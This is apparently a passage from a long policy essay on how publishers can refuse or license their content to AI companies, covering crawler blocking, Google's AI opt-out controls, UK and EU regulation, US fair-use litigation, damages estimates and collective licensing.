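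TollBit, which sells tools for charging bots, estimated that about 13% of AI bot requests in the second quarter of 2025 ignored robots.txt, up from 3.3% at the end of 2024. TollBit benefits if publishers worry about this, but such a count misses bots that pass as people, so the true share could be higher. The figures suggest robots.txt still stops most identifiable AI crawlers, which makes it far more useful against companies that care about their reputation than against anonymous scrapers.

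### Copies the owner doesn't control

Blocking doesn't remove existing copies, such as those in the Common Crawl archive. Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic in November 2025 that Common Crawl had copied many subscriber-only articles in full, because its crawler doesn't run the browser code that hides them.

Other copies are on websites that set their own access rules. A news agency's story may appear on hundreds of client sites, and if even one of them fails to restrict access, AI companies can still get it. Blogs and other sites that quote or republish articles also leave that text available, as the Swiss researchers found with The New York Times. A publisher could tighten its syndication contracts, but it has no contract with people who only quote it.

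Data brokers such as Exa, Parallel and Tavily also sell copies. Exa charges $1 for the full text of 1,000 pages, according to Pachal, so a million articles would cost $1,000. Parallel says that more than 100,000 developers use its tools. Jonathan Roberts, chief innovation officer of the American magazine publisher People Inc., complains that brokers "do not create things, they resell things".

A publisher can try to block a broker's crawler like any other. If the block fails, the publisher can't see which AI products use its articles, so it doesn't know whom to ask for payment. It also has to compete with a seller that charges a tenth of a cent per page and doesn't pay for reporting. The publisher could still charge more than the broker if a direct licence offered better-organised text, faster delivery or legal safety, but AI companies would then be paying the difference for those extras,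 not for the articles themselves.

Reddit has gone to court to stop AI companies from taking its content without permission. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic, alleging that the company's bots had visited its site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had stopped them. In October 2025 it sued Perplexity, along with SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, which it accused of helping to collect the data. By Reddit's account, the firms in the second case took the posts from Google's search results, which display extracts of Reddit pages because Reddit allows Google's crawler. Reddit says it published a test post that only Google could reach, and that Perplexity repeated its contents within hours.

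If Reddit is right, letting in one crawler can make it pointless to block the others. Reddit has more to lose from this than most owners because it already sells access to Google and OpenAI. Those customers have less reason to renew at the same price if their competitors get the posts for free.

Books raise a similar problem. Rosenblat and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's models recognised the paid parts of 34 technical books from O'Reilly Media, which had no licensing agreement with OpenAI at the time. O'Reilly gives away the first and fourth chapters of each book and the first 1,500 characters of every other chapter. The researchers split the books into 13,962 passages of roughly 120 words and used another company's model to write three paraphrases of each. They then tested whether OpenAI's models could pick the original from the four versions, presenting them in all 24 possible orders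 so that a tendency to choose the first answer couldn't affect the result.

A good model can often spot human prose in a book it has never seen. GPT-4o picked the original 78% of the time in books published after its training data ended. The researchers therefore calculated the chance that a model would do better on a randomly chosen older book than on a randomly chosen newer one. For a model that recognised nothing, that chance should be about 50%. On the paid text, it was 82% for GPT-4o, 54% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and 56% for the smaller GPT-4o Mini.

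This is suggestive, but the sample was small. The GPT-4o comparison used 24 books, of which only five were newer, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 60% to 96%. The researchers also found that two books they had classed as unseen were contaminated. GPT-4o recognised the paid text more than the free text, but that difference did not persist when the researchers compared passages of similar style and position. One of the three authors, Tim O'Reilly, runs the publisher.

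The test also doesn't show how the text reached OpenAI, if it did. All the books were in LibGen, a pirate library, but passages could also have come from quotations or from users pasting them into ChatGPT. The route hardly matters for bargaining, because O'Reilly's paywall could have worked perfectly and still not have kept the books out of the training data.

### Google's joint control of search and AI

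Most publishers can block OpenAI's crawlers without losing many readers, but they can't do the same with Google's. Google's main crawler, Googlebot, copies pages for the search index, which Google also uses for AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) and AI Mode (a conversational form of search). For the first two years of AI Overviews, an owner could keep a page out of them only by giving up something in ordinary search.

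Google now offers several controls that cover different products. The table draws on Google's help page *Search generative AI control* and PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle*, except for the nosnippet entry, which comes from the marketing agency Digital Applied (2026).

| Control | What the owner withholds | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| noindex, a tag on a page | The page's place in Google Search, including AI features | All search traffic to the page |
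| nosnippet, a tag on a page | The page's text in AI search features | The extract under the ordinary search link also disappears |
| Google-Extended, an entry in robots.txt | Text for training future Gemini models and for live answers in the Gemini app and Vertex AI, Google's service for developers | AI Overviews and AI Mode can still use the page |
| Search generative AI control, a setting for a site or part of one | Text and links in AI Overviews and AI Mode | No traffic from those features; no effect on training |

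Google-Extended is a robots.txt entry that governs how Google may use its copy of a page. It has no separate crawler, and Googlebot copies the page regardless of the entry. An owner that wants to stay in ordinary search but refuse both AI summaries and training has to use Google-Extended and the newer search setting.

The search setting is the first that lets a site leave AI Overviews and keep its normal search listing. In *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, Google announced a test with some British sites on 3 June 2026 and promised that the choice would not affect ranking in the rest of Search. *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that everyone worldwide had access by 1 September. Sites remain in the AI features unless they opt out. Google's help page warns that after a site opts out, other sites' content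 will still be available and "may appear similar to yours".

### What regulators have required

Google announced its test on the same day the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered it to give publishers a choice. The CMA could do so because in October 2025 it had designated Google as having strategic market status in search, a legal category for firms with entrenched power in a digital market. According to the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the order covers everyone who makes content available on the web, from newspapers to hobbyists.

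Google must let owners withhold their pages from training, including fine-tuning (further training for a particular task), and from use in live answers, both inside and outside Search. It must not rank pages lower because their owners refuse. For live answers in Search, owners must be able to choose separately for each directory and each page. Google also has to tell owners how often its AI features show their content and how often people click through, which should help them estimate what they would lose by refusing. It may combine the figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode, although many publishers had asked for separate ones.

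The order doesn't require Google to remove text from models that already contain it. It also lets Google obtain opted-out pages through open-source datasets. The Financial Times, the Guardian's owner and others objected to this, but the CMA reasoned that such datasets are available to anyone. This is fair to Google, but it means that a publisher's opt-out doesn't cover copies in a public archive.

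Publishers had also wanted Google to run separate crawlers for search and AI, as OpenAI does, so that they could check for themselves what Google was taking. Google called this an extreme remedy. The CMA decided that better controls would achieve much the same result with less burden, partly because a second crawler would add a small load to an enormous number of sites. Googlebot already accounted for about half of all crawler visits in May 2025, according to figures the CMA cites.

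Outside Search, the CMA did not require Google to give publishers separate choices over training and live answers. Google had objected that publishers would allow live answers, which bring them visitors, but refuse the training that makes the product possible. Publishers replied that the two uses have different values and that they could bargain better if they could sell them separately. Google-Extended covers both uses, so a newspaper that wants to offer the Gemini app today's news but keep that news out of the next model's training would have to negotiate those terms with Google directly.

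The CMA expects its order to improve publishers' bargaining position. But in the same decision, it says that letting them withhold text from training should not significantly reduce the quality of Google's models, partly because Google's index is already so large. If publishers' refusals barely affect the product, Google has little reason to pay to prevent them. However, the CMA also mentions that Google could pay for content to avoid any loss of quality, so it evidently thinks some owners' text would be worth buying.

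Some publishers told the CMA that AI Overviews are now so prominent that they would not dare to opt out of them. They wanted the CMA to move on to fair terms, including payment. In January 2026, the CMA had said in *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026) that it would wait 12 months to see how the first measures worked before deciding on fair terms. In June it said it would act sooner if necessary. The CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026) gave Google until 3 December 2026 to comply, and another three months to add the page-level control. So as of December 2026, British publishers have a legal right to refuse Google's AI without leaving Search, but no right to be paid if they accept.

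The European Commission has gone less far, opening an investigation into Google's use of publishers' content in December 2025. Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026) describes a questionnaire on whether publishers would use Google's new control and what would influence their decision. These are sensible questions, because the control would change little if no publisher could realistically use it. The answers, due by 28 August, could determine whether the Commission accepts the control as a solution or pursues a fine.

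Google launched AI Overviews in France on 22 July 2026, and in October five French publisher groups complained to the Commission that publishers still lacked effective control. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, notes that the groups' public statement includes no traffic figures and that they have not published the complaint itself. Their evidence will become part of the existing investigation, which could end in binding changes or a fine of up to 10% of Google's worldwide revenue. The Commission had not reached a decision when Rijo reported on the complaint at the end of October.

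### What refusal costs

An owner that leaves AI Overviews gives up its links in them. Google says the feature has more than 2.5 billion monthly users, though it does not say how many of them click on a link. What the owner gains depends on whether Google can write an equally good summary from competitors' pages. If it can, readers will still find their answer above the search results, and the owner will only have lost its links. If it can't, the summary will get worse or disappear, and more readers should scroll down to the owner's ordinary listing.

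Owners gain most from withholding content that is hard to replace. A magazine might do well to withdraw its own tests of forty tents while leaving its coverage of election results available. This is why it matters whether owners can withhold individual pages rather than a whole site. The CMA says that many sites have some pages they could realistically withdraw and others they could not.

Blocking other companies' crawlers may also hurt publishers. *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) compares news publishers that blocked AI bots with those that did not, before and after the blocks began. It estimates that blocking reduced large publishers' total traffic by 23% and their human traffic by 14%. Total traffic can include the blocked bots, so part of the 23% drop may not reflect lost readers.

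The estimated 14% loss of human audience is harder to dismiss, though there are reasons to doubt it. The estimate depends on the assumption that the publishers that blocked would otherwise have had the same audience trend as the rest, and they may have blocked because they already expected to lose readers. Chatbots also send most news sites only a small share of their visitors, so it is not obvious how losing those links could reduce the audience that much. Perhaps people who see a publication's name in an answer visit it later by another route. It would be unwise to treat 14% as the typical loss from blocking, but the study is evidence against assuming that blocking has no effect on readership.

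Digiday calls the choice a catch-22 because publishers must either block AI crawlers and risk becoming invisible or give their work away. The risk is greater for a small publication that relies on strangers finding it than for one whose readers subscribe and visit directly. Publications with loyal readers can therefore hold out longer, regardless of how much their text is worth to an AI company.

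### People Inc. and Wikipedia

People Inc., which publishes People, InStyle and Investopedia, is the usual example of a publisher that blocked AI bots before selling access to its content. Roberts told Pachal that tens of thousands of bots now try to copy its sites every day, and that the company blocks all but 38. It adopted Cloudflare's blocking in 2025, then announced agreements with Microsoft that November and Meta that December.

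The sequence fits the idea that blocking leads AI companies to negotiate, but it is only one case, and OpenAI had already signed with People Inc. in May 2024. Publishers told Digiday that AI companies were more willing to discuss paying for retrieval after Cloudflare's change in July 2025, but they did not credit the change for the four or five deals that some of them had. People Inc. also owns many recipes, product tests and financial explanations that stay useful for years, which would make it an attractive supplier anyway. A publisher whose news is easily replaced by other outlets' coverage could block AI companies in the same way without getting the same response.

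Even People Inc. has not blocked Googlebot. Its chief executive, Neil Vogel, has complained that Google uses one crawler for search and AI, so he cannot refuse one without the other. In late 2025 he said that Google search supplied 24% of the company's traffic, down from 54% two years earlier. As Google's AI answers keep more readers on its own pages, Google sends publishers fewer readers, and they have less to lose by blocking its crawler. This weakens Google's hold over publishers, though they may be much poorer by then.

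Pachal doubts that blocking everything will get publishers much further. One executive said at a recent Digiday event that talks with AI companies had all but stopped. Pachal favours charging for metered access, as Cloudflare's payment scheme does. His advice is closer to People Inc.'s policy than it sounds, since the company already chooses which bots to admit and has let in 38. Charging also requires blocking, because an AI company whose crawler can get in free has no reason to pay.

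Wikipedia can't withhold its text, because its open licence permits copying, and the Wikimedia Foundation even offers complete copies for download. But the Foundation owns the servers, and AI companies' crawlers are expensive to serve. People tend to read popular articles, which Wikipedia stores on nearby servers, while crawlers request obscure ones that it must fetch from the main data centres. In April 2025 the Foundation said that bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of its most expensive traffic.

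The Wikimedia Foundation sells a service, Wikimedia Enterprise, that delivers articles and updates in an organised form at high speed. CJR's *AI Agents Are Coming for News. Can Publishers Reclaim Control?* says that AI companies scraped Wikipedia for years although this service existed, and began to sign agreements only after the Foundation complained publicly. This is slightly too simple, because Google became a customer in 2022, but most of the well-known companies signed up later. In January 2026 the Foundation announced that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity were customers too.

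These companies are paying for fast, reliable delivery of the newest version, which the Foundation can withhold. They need it every day, so the payments could well last. But a company that finds the service too expensive can download the free copy and update it itself, so the Foundation can't charge much more than that work would cost, however much the articles are worth.

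## What copyright law lets owners refuse

A website's barriers can make its text harder for an AI company to copy, and copyright law can make the company pay for copying it. Both affect V₀ in the Nash formula, which is what the company has if its talks with an owner fail. If the law lets anyone copy for free, a company that turns down a licence can still use every page its crawlers reach. A licence then offers only convenience and better access, such as a well-organised feed or the pages behind a login. If unlicensed copying infringes copyright, the company has to do without the text or risk paying damages, so the owner's refusal is a real threat. The owner's outside option also improves, because an owner without a deal can sue.

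American courts decide whether copying is fair use by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the work. The first factor favors a use that is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose and doesn't merely replace the original. Courts consider each use separately, so an AI company's training could qualify as fair use even if its retrieval doesn't.

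### The 2025 rulings on training

In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled, two days apart, for companies that had trained language models on books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the company had bought print books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It had also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries. Judge William Alsup held that training on the books and scanning the purchased ones were fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not.

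This leaves most authors with little to sell for training. A developer that wants a particular novel can buy one copy, perhaps second-hand, and scan it, so the novelist can't expect a licence to fetch much more than that costs. Writers can expect even less for an article that anyone can read free online.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the case in which Meta's expert found that a single book made no measurable difference to a model, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the company. But he thought that most cases like it should go the other way because of market dilution. A model trained on books can produce so many competing ones that human authors sell less, even if it never copies anyone's sentences. Someone who writes a gardening guide might lose sales to thousands of machine-written ones. Chhabria wrote that developers "will generally need to pay copyright holders". Meta won because the thirteen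 authors who sued had barely raised this argument and had no useful evidence for it.

Legal scholars describe the result in *Kadrey* differently. Sag counts it as the second decision to find training fair. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarises it as holding that training is usually not fair use and that Meta won because the other side was poorly represented. Both are right, since Sag is describing the outcome and Contreras the reasoning. Other judges don't have to follow the dilution theory, because it didn't decide the case. Alsup had already rejected a similar argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing works. *AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation* (2026), by the large law firm Morrison Foerster, describes an emerging consensus that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative,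 but sharp disagreement on other issues.

Dilution also harms authors collectively. Leaving one gardening guide out of the training data would not stop the flood of new ones. Sag argues that individual rights fit such collective harms poorly. This mismatch resembles the one between total and marginal value, but a court that accepted the dilution theory could still award damages to each owner, however little that owner's book had contributed.

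### Why Anthropic paid $1.5 billion

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated library. The company agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, and Alsup gave the deal preliminary approval in September 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Will Continue to Dominate California IP Litigation in 2026* (2025) reports. The settlement covers about 482,000 books, or roughly $3,000 a book before legal fees. The library held seven million copies, but the settlement leaves out duplicates and books whose owners hadn't registered them in time with the US Copyright Office.

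Registration makes an owner eligible for statutory damages, which don't require proof of loss. A court can award between $750 and $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 482,000 books, the total could have ranged from about $360 million to about $72 billion. Alsup had already decided that the pirated library wasn't fair use, so Anthropic's main uncertainty was how much a jury would award within that range.

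Anthropic paid $3,000 a book because of how it had acquired the books, not because it had trained on them. Under Alsup's ruling, it would have owed only the purchase price if it had bought a copy of each. The settlement released the company from claims about its past conduct and gave it no licence for future training. Any developer that buys its books from now on can avoid a similar bill.

### The New York Times and other publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft

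The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Judge Sidney Stein, in Manhattan, is hearing its case together with cases brought by the Daily News and its sister papers, the Center for Investigative Reporting, The Intercept, and Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and PCMag. On 4 September 2026, both sides asked him for summary judgment, a decision without a trial on points where the evidence leaves no real dispute. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that the publishers are suing over more than 10.8 million works, about six million of them from the Times. OpenAI says the publishers' experts think it trained on only 6.3 million.

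Stein does not appear to have ruled on the motions yet. OpenAI's running account of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, listed no decision as of 25 November 2026.

OpenAI argues that it trained on the articles to learn patterns of language and facts about the world, whereas the publishers wrote them for human readers. It also says its models almost never repeat the articles. Its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 verbatim reproductions. The publishers' experts tried to force the models to reproduce articles, using more than 250 million prompts and some models that the public can't use. By OpenAI's account, they extracted text from fewer than 2.6% of the works they tested, and from those works they extracted less than 4.4% of the text on average.

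OpenAI compares this with the Google Books case of 2015. The Second Circuit, the appeals court whose decisions bind Stein, let Google scan whole books for a search service that showed short passages, even though the plaintiffs' experts had extracted 16% of a book. OpenAI also denies that it has harmed the publishers. The Times has more subscribers than ever, and Avi Goldfarb, an economist working for OpenAI, found that starting to use ChatGPT had no effect on people's visits to the publishers' sites.

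In a reply summarised in PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), the publishers argue that training and retrieval for ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both serve the original purpose of their articles, which is to deliver news to readers. They also say that OpenAI and Microsoft must prove there is no market harm. In their view, harm to potential markets counts as well as harm to existing ones, so the Times's record subscriptions don't settle the matter. Other AI developers already pay for news, which the publishers treat as evidence that OpenAI's copying without payment costs them licence fees.

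The publishers have also adopted Chhabria's dilution theory. According to PPC Land, they calculate in their September brief that generating a million 500-word news-style articles would cost about $6,800 at OpenAI's published prices, or less than a cent each. They also describe a company with four employees that runs 200 machine-written publications. This is more evidence than the authors offered in *Kadrey*, but it shows only that imitation news is cheap to produce. The publishers would still have to show that readers or advertisers have switched to it.

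Another of their claims resembles the piracy claim in *Bartz*. OpenAI obtained a collection of 1.8 million Times articles, published between 1987 and 2007, under a licence that allowed only non-commercial linguistic education, research and technology development. If Stein follows Alsup and treats acquiring a copy as a separate use, OpenAI could owe damages for how it acquired the articles even if training on them was fair use. Sag thinks courts should consider the source of a copy only when assessing market harm.

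One of the publishers' arguments is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI companies can't do without them. In 2023, in a case about Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince, the Supreme Court held that a copier whose purpose overlaps with the original's needs a particular justification for copying. The publishers say OpenAI and Microsoft had none, because the companies' own experts admit that the models did not need news content to generalise. This argument may help in court, but a negotiator for OpenAI could cite the same admission to explain why the company won't pay much to train on news. Publishers can reasonably reply that a model does need news to answer questions about yesterday's events, but that is a much better argument for a retrieval fee than for a training fee.

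The federal government has taken OpenAI's side on training. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) argues that training shows the public nothing, so it can't replace an article, and that copyright doesn't protect writers from general competition. It notes that Joan Didion typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how the sentences worked, and says that by Chhabria's logic she would have been liable to Hemingway each time she published. It also warns that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford licence fees, and that old media companies with large archives would collect most of the money.

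The statement doesn't bind Stein. The publishers want him to give it no weight because it ignored the evidence in the case and the Copyright Office's views, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026). The Office appeared to endorse a dilution theory in a 2025 report. Outside groups have filed briefs on both sides. PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026) lists law professors and AI start-ups among the supporters of authors and publishers.

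### The first appeals ruling

The first US appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use decided against the developer. Ross Intelligence trained a legal search engine on about 25,000 memos, which its contractors wrote by drawing on thousands of headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. Headnotes are short statements of the points of law in a judgment. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the Third Circuit held on 29 September 2026 that this was not fair use, because Ross aspired to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

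Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, a rights-holders' group, draws a broad lesson from the ruling in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), thinks the court was wrong even to protect the headnotes. The Third Circuit's decisions don't bind a Manhattan judge, and Ross's program only found passages in existing judgments, whereas ChatGPT writes new text. The ruling probably matters most to specialist publishers. A medical publisher could use it against a company that trains a competing medical reference tool on its articles, but a novelist would have more trouble using it against the maker of a general chatbot.

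Trial courts are still deciding cases about general-purpose models. In October 2026, the judge hearing music publishers' claims over song lyrics seemed open to Anthropic's fair use defence, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that she called the company's arguments "slippery" at a later hearing.

### Facts and live answers

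Because copyright doesn't cover facts, it does little for publishers whose most valuable product is information. OpenAI's brief gives the example that the new iPhone's battery lasts 24 hours and 31 minutes. Somebody had to run a test to get that figure, and product tests are among the hardest content for an AI company to replace. But once the tester publishes the figure, copyright lets ChatGPT and every other website repeat it. To keep control of the number, the tester has to put it behind a login or sell it under a contract that forbids passing it on.

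American law once gave news organisations a little protection beyond copyright. In 1918 the Supreme Court gave the Associated Press a remedy against a rival agency that was taking its breaking stories, under what lawyers call the hot-news doctrine. Later courts narrowed the doctrine severely, and in April 2025 Judge Stein dismissed the publishers' hot-news claims.

Publishers still have a claim over retrieval, because a program has to copy at least part of an article before it can extract a fact. OpenAI argues that this copying is fair use because users see only the facts, reworded by ChatGPT, not the excerpts they came from. The publishers reply that someone who asks ChatGPT about today's news wants what the article was written to provide.

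The publishers' case looks stronger on retrieval than on training, since an answer can compete with an article the day the article is published. The publishers can also cite a 2013 ruling by another judge in the same court against Meltwater, a monitoring service that sent its customers extracts from Associated Press stories. But Meltwater passed on the agency's own words, while ChatGPT mostly paraphrases. Neither *Bartz* nor *Kadrey* dealt with retrieval, and the Justice Department confined its argument to training.

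As a fallback, OpenAI argues that the publishers gave it an implied licence, which is permission inferred from their behaviour. It announced its browsing tool in March 2023 and explained how to block it through robots.txt. Times employees discussed the announcement within days, but the newspaper waited nearly a year before blocking the tool. OpenAI says it could reasonably take this as consent. The publishers answer that copyright is not an opt-out system and that they had objected in their terms of use.

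Even if Stein accepts the implied licence, it covers only copies made before a site blocked the tool, so owners could end it for future copies by blocking now. But a robots.txt entry has limited legal force. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis’ Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had broken a law against circumventing access controls. Ziff Davis had failed to show that its instructions to bots counted as a technological barrier. An owner who wants that law's protection probably needs a stronger barrier, such as a login.

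Publishers would keep some leverage over retrieval even if OpenAI won completely in court. The Justice Department notes that they can license real-time, paywalled and proprietary material whatever the courts decide about training. An AI company that can't get past the login has to pay for that material or go without it. This leverage depends on being able to keep AI companies out, so a publisher that shows everything to every visitor has little of it.

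### Licences as evidence

Publishers' argument is circular when they cite existing licences as proof of harm. A publisher says that OpenAI's copying cost it a licence fee, but OpenAI owed a fee only if the copying was not fair use, which is what the court has to decide. If courts always counted lost fees as harm, an owner could defeat any claim of fair use by offering to sell permission.

The Second Circuit has partly accepted the argument. In 1994 it ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose researchers had photocopied journal articles, and it counted the lost licence fees because a clearing house already sold licences for such copying. But it said lost fees count only in markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop, and it later held that owners can't claim a market in transformative uses. Both Alsup and Chhabria refused to count lost fees for training, and Sag agrees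 with them. Today's AI licences are therefore likely to help the publishers only if Stein decides that training, or retrieval, isn't very transformative. Retrieval looks more like Texaco's photocopying, so the licences may help the publishers more there.

The argument also affects negotiations outside court. An AI company that signs a licence for training gives evidence to everyone who is suing it, so it has a reason to avoid such licences or to describe the payment as one for display, access or technical help. A publisher has the opposite incentive and might accept a lower fee if the contract explicitly says the money is for training. The Times has sued three AI companies while licensing its work to a fourth, according to PPC Land. That licence may be useful to the Times as evidence, in addition to the fee it brings in.

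Current contract prices therefore partly reflect the lawsuits, and that part of the price should disappear at renewal if the courts rule that training is fair use.

### The European Union and Britain

A European owner can refuse training in advance. Under a 2019 EU directive, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for text and data mining, even for profit, unless the owner has reserved the right. For online material, the reservation must be machine-readable.

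Courts have enforced the requirement that objections be machine-readable. Taylor Wessing's *AI & Copyright Case Tracker* describes a Danish case in which BoligPortal, a housing website, had stated its objection in ordinary language on its web page. In May 2026 an appeal court held that this wasn't machine-readable, overturning an earlier ruling in the company's favour. The court cited a German decision of December 2025 that supported this view, in a photographer's case against the dataset maker LAION. An owner who objects only in the terms of service may therefore have lost the right to refuse.

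A Munich court was tougher on OpenAI in November 2025. GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters, showed that OpenAI's models had memorised well-known lyrics and could reproduce them. The court held that memorising the lyrics was itself copying and that the text and data mining exception didn't cover it. The ruling helps owners of short, famous texts that appear on thousands of pages. It may do less for newspapers, because OpenAI's models seem to reproduce articles only rarely.

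The same directive gives press publishers a separate right, relevant to live answers, over online uses of their articles for two years after publication. The right doesn't cover facts or very short extracts, which are much of what an AI product needs. In 2025 a Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice how the right applies to chatbots.

On paper, British law is stricter about training, because its exception for text and data analysis covers only non-commercial research. In 2024 the government proposed a broader exception with an EU-style opt-out, which creators' groups strongly opposed. But a developer can train elsewhere. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, it dropped its main claim about training because it couldn't show that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court held that the finished model was not an infringing copy,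 since it didn't store Getty's pictures. If that reasoning stands, a company can train a model abroad and sell it in Britain without paying British owners.

The EU has tried to close this gap through its AI Act, which requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for respecting opt-outs, wherever they train those models. This gives European owners a better way to refuse than British owners have, but it doesn't oblige anyone to buy from them.

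### What a lawsuit is worth

The simplest way to value a lawsuit is to multiply the damages by the chance of winning. If OpenAI expected a 20% chance of having to pay $1 billion, it should be willing to settle for about $200 million plus the legal fees it would save. The publishers should accept anything above $200 million minus their own remaining legal costs. Legal costs are small compared with the damages here.

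The New York Times' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) seeks billions of dollars. At the statutory minimum of $750 a work, 10.8 million works would bring $8.1 billion, but several disputes could reduce that total, including how many of the works OpenAI used and how many were registered in time. As Nieman Lab explains, owners have to register their works before they can sue for infringement. To claim statutory damages, they generally need to have registered before the copying began or within three months of publication. In the Anthropic case, the eligible books came to about 7% of the copies in the pirate libraries. Newspapers may have a larger share of eligible works because they can register many issues at once.

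The parties also disagree about whether each article or each issue of the newspaper counts as one work. The Times's six million articles date from 1928 to 2024, when it printed about 35,000 daily issues. The table applies the $750 minimum per work to both possibilities, using an invented 20% chance that the publishers win.

| Works that count | Number | Minimum damages | Value at a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
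| Every asserted work | 10.8 million | $8.1 billion | $1.62 billion |
| Works the publishers' experts say OpenAI trained on | 6.3 million | $4.7 billion | $945 million |
| The same share as in the Anthropic settlement | 740,000 | $555 million | $111 million |
| Daily issues of the Times only | 35,000 | $26 million | $5 million |

These are minimums. A jury that found wilful infringement could award up to 200 times as much per work, which gives OpenAI a reason to settle even if it thinks it will probably win. But the table shows how much depends on legal questions unrelated to the articles' usefulness. The works in the case include sports results from July 1941 and a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics. Each carries the same $750 minimum as a prize-winning investigation if it has a valid copyright and counts as a separate work.

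A single ruling can also change the claim's value. Suppose Stein rules that training is fair use and the publishers' chance of eventually winning falls from 20% to 5%. In the first row of the table, their claim drops from $1.62 billion to $405 million. If he rules for them and their chance rises to 70%, it increases to $5.67 billion. ChatGPT would depend on the articles just as much either way. An owner whose leverage comes from being needed doesn't face this risk, though it could lose leverage to substitutes.

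Damages also compensate owners for copying that has already happened, so even a very large settlement may be little guide to what the company would offer for next year's articles.

Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) says a victory for the Times could severely disrupt the AI industry's business models. It would certainly be expensive, and it would benefit publishers for longer than damages would, because companies would need permission to train on each new article. But a company could still decide not to ask. In the 100-archive example, each owner that negotiated alone got only 0.42, even though every owner already had the right to refuse.

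## Joint refusal and collective licensing

An owner's refusal harms an AI company more when other owners refuse at the same time. Premise 5 is that owners can hold out long enough, alone or with others. Most can't do so alone, so the premise depends on whether they can form a group big enough to harm the company and keep the group together until the company pays.

### What a group can threaten

In the 100-archive example, the company earns $909 million from all 100 archives and loses only $0.83 million if one owner withdraws. The table shows what it would lose, in millions of dollars, if owners withdrew as a group.

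| Owners withholding together | Company's loss | Loss per member | Loss added by the last member to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 76 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 90 | 409 | 4.5 | 24 |
| 100 | 909 | 9.1 | 91 |

If half of the owners act together, they can threaten only 8% of the company's earnings, because the other half supply most of what it needs. The last ten owners to join add 500 to the earnings at risk, more than the first 90 combined.

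Under an even split, each member of a group of 90 gets half of the loss per member, or about 2.3. An owner who stays outside the group can do better. While the 90 hold out, the company has only ten archives, and losing one of those would cost it 26, so each outsider could ask for 13. Many owners would therefore prefer to stay outside the group, even though all of them would like it to exist.

Members also have a reason to leave. Suppose all 100 owners are holding out for a joint deal worth 4.55 each. The company has no text, so one archive would be worth 91 to it, and it could offer a defector as much as 45, though it probably wouldn't have to. If it offered 6 to each of the first 23 owners to sign, those 23 would do better than under the joint deal. The other 77 could then threaten the company with a loss of only 212 and would get about 1.4 each. The company would pay about 244 for all 100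 archives instead of 455. An owner who expected others to accept would therefore hurry to be among the first 23.

AI companies may already be doing something similar. Madhav Chinnappa, a former Google executive who now advises the publisher Mediahuis, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. OpenAI may just want the best-known source in each market, but these deals remove the member that a national group would miss most.

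These calculations also assume that the company has no old copies. In practice, AI companies have many, so a joint refusal gets its force from new writing and from pages that AI products need to fetch.

### Competition law

Publishers who agree to refuse a customer, or to charge it a common price, risk breaking the law. American courts usually treat price-fixing among competitors as illegal without asking whether the price was reasonable, and they are often nearly as strict about joint refusals to deal. European law has similar prohibitions. Publishers cannot normally defend such an agreement by pointing to the customer's size.

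Music shows how collective licensing can survive these rules, and how much bargaining power it gives up to do so. ASCAP and BMI, two American bodies that license songs for performance and broadcast, sell access to their whole catalogues for a single fee. In 1979 the Supreme Court declined to treat this as automatically illegal, partly because no individual songwriter could offer such a licence. But under court-approved settlements that date from 1941, both bodies must license anyone who applies, and a federal judge sets the fee if the two sides can't agree. Their members can also sell licences directly. The system lets songwriters collect money efficiently, but they can't use it to keep their songs off the radio together until stations pay more.

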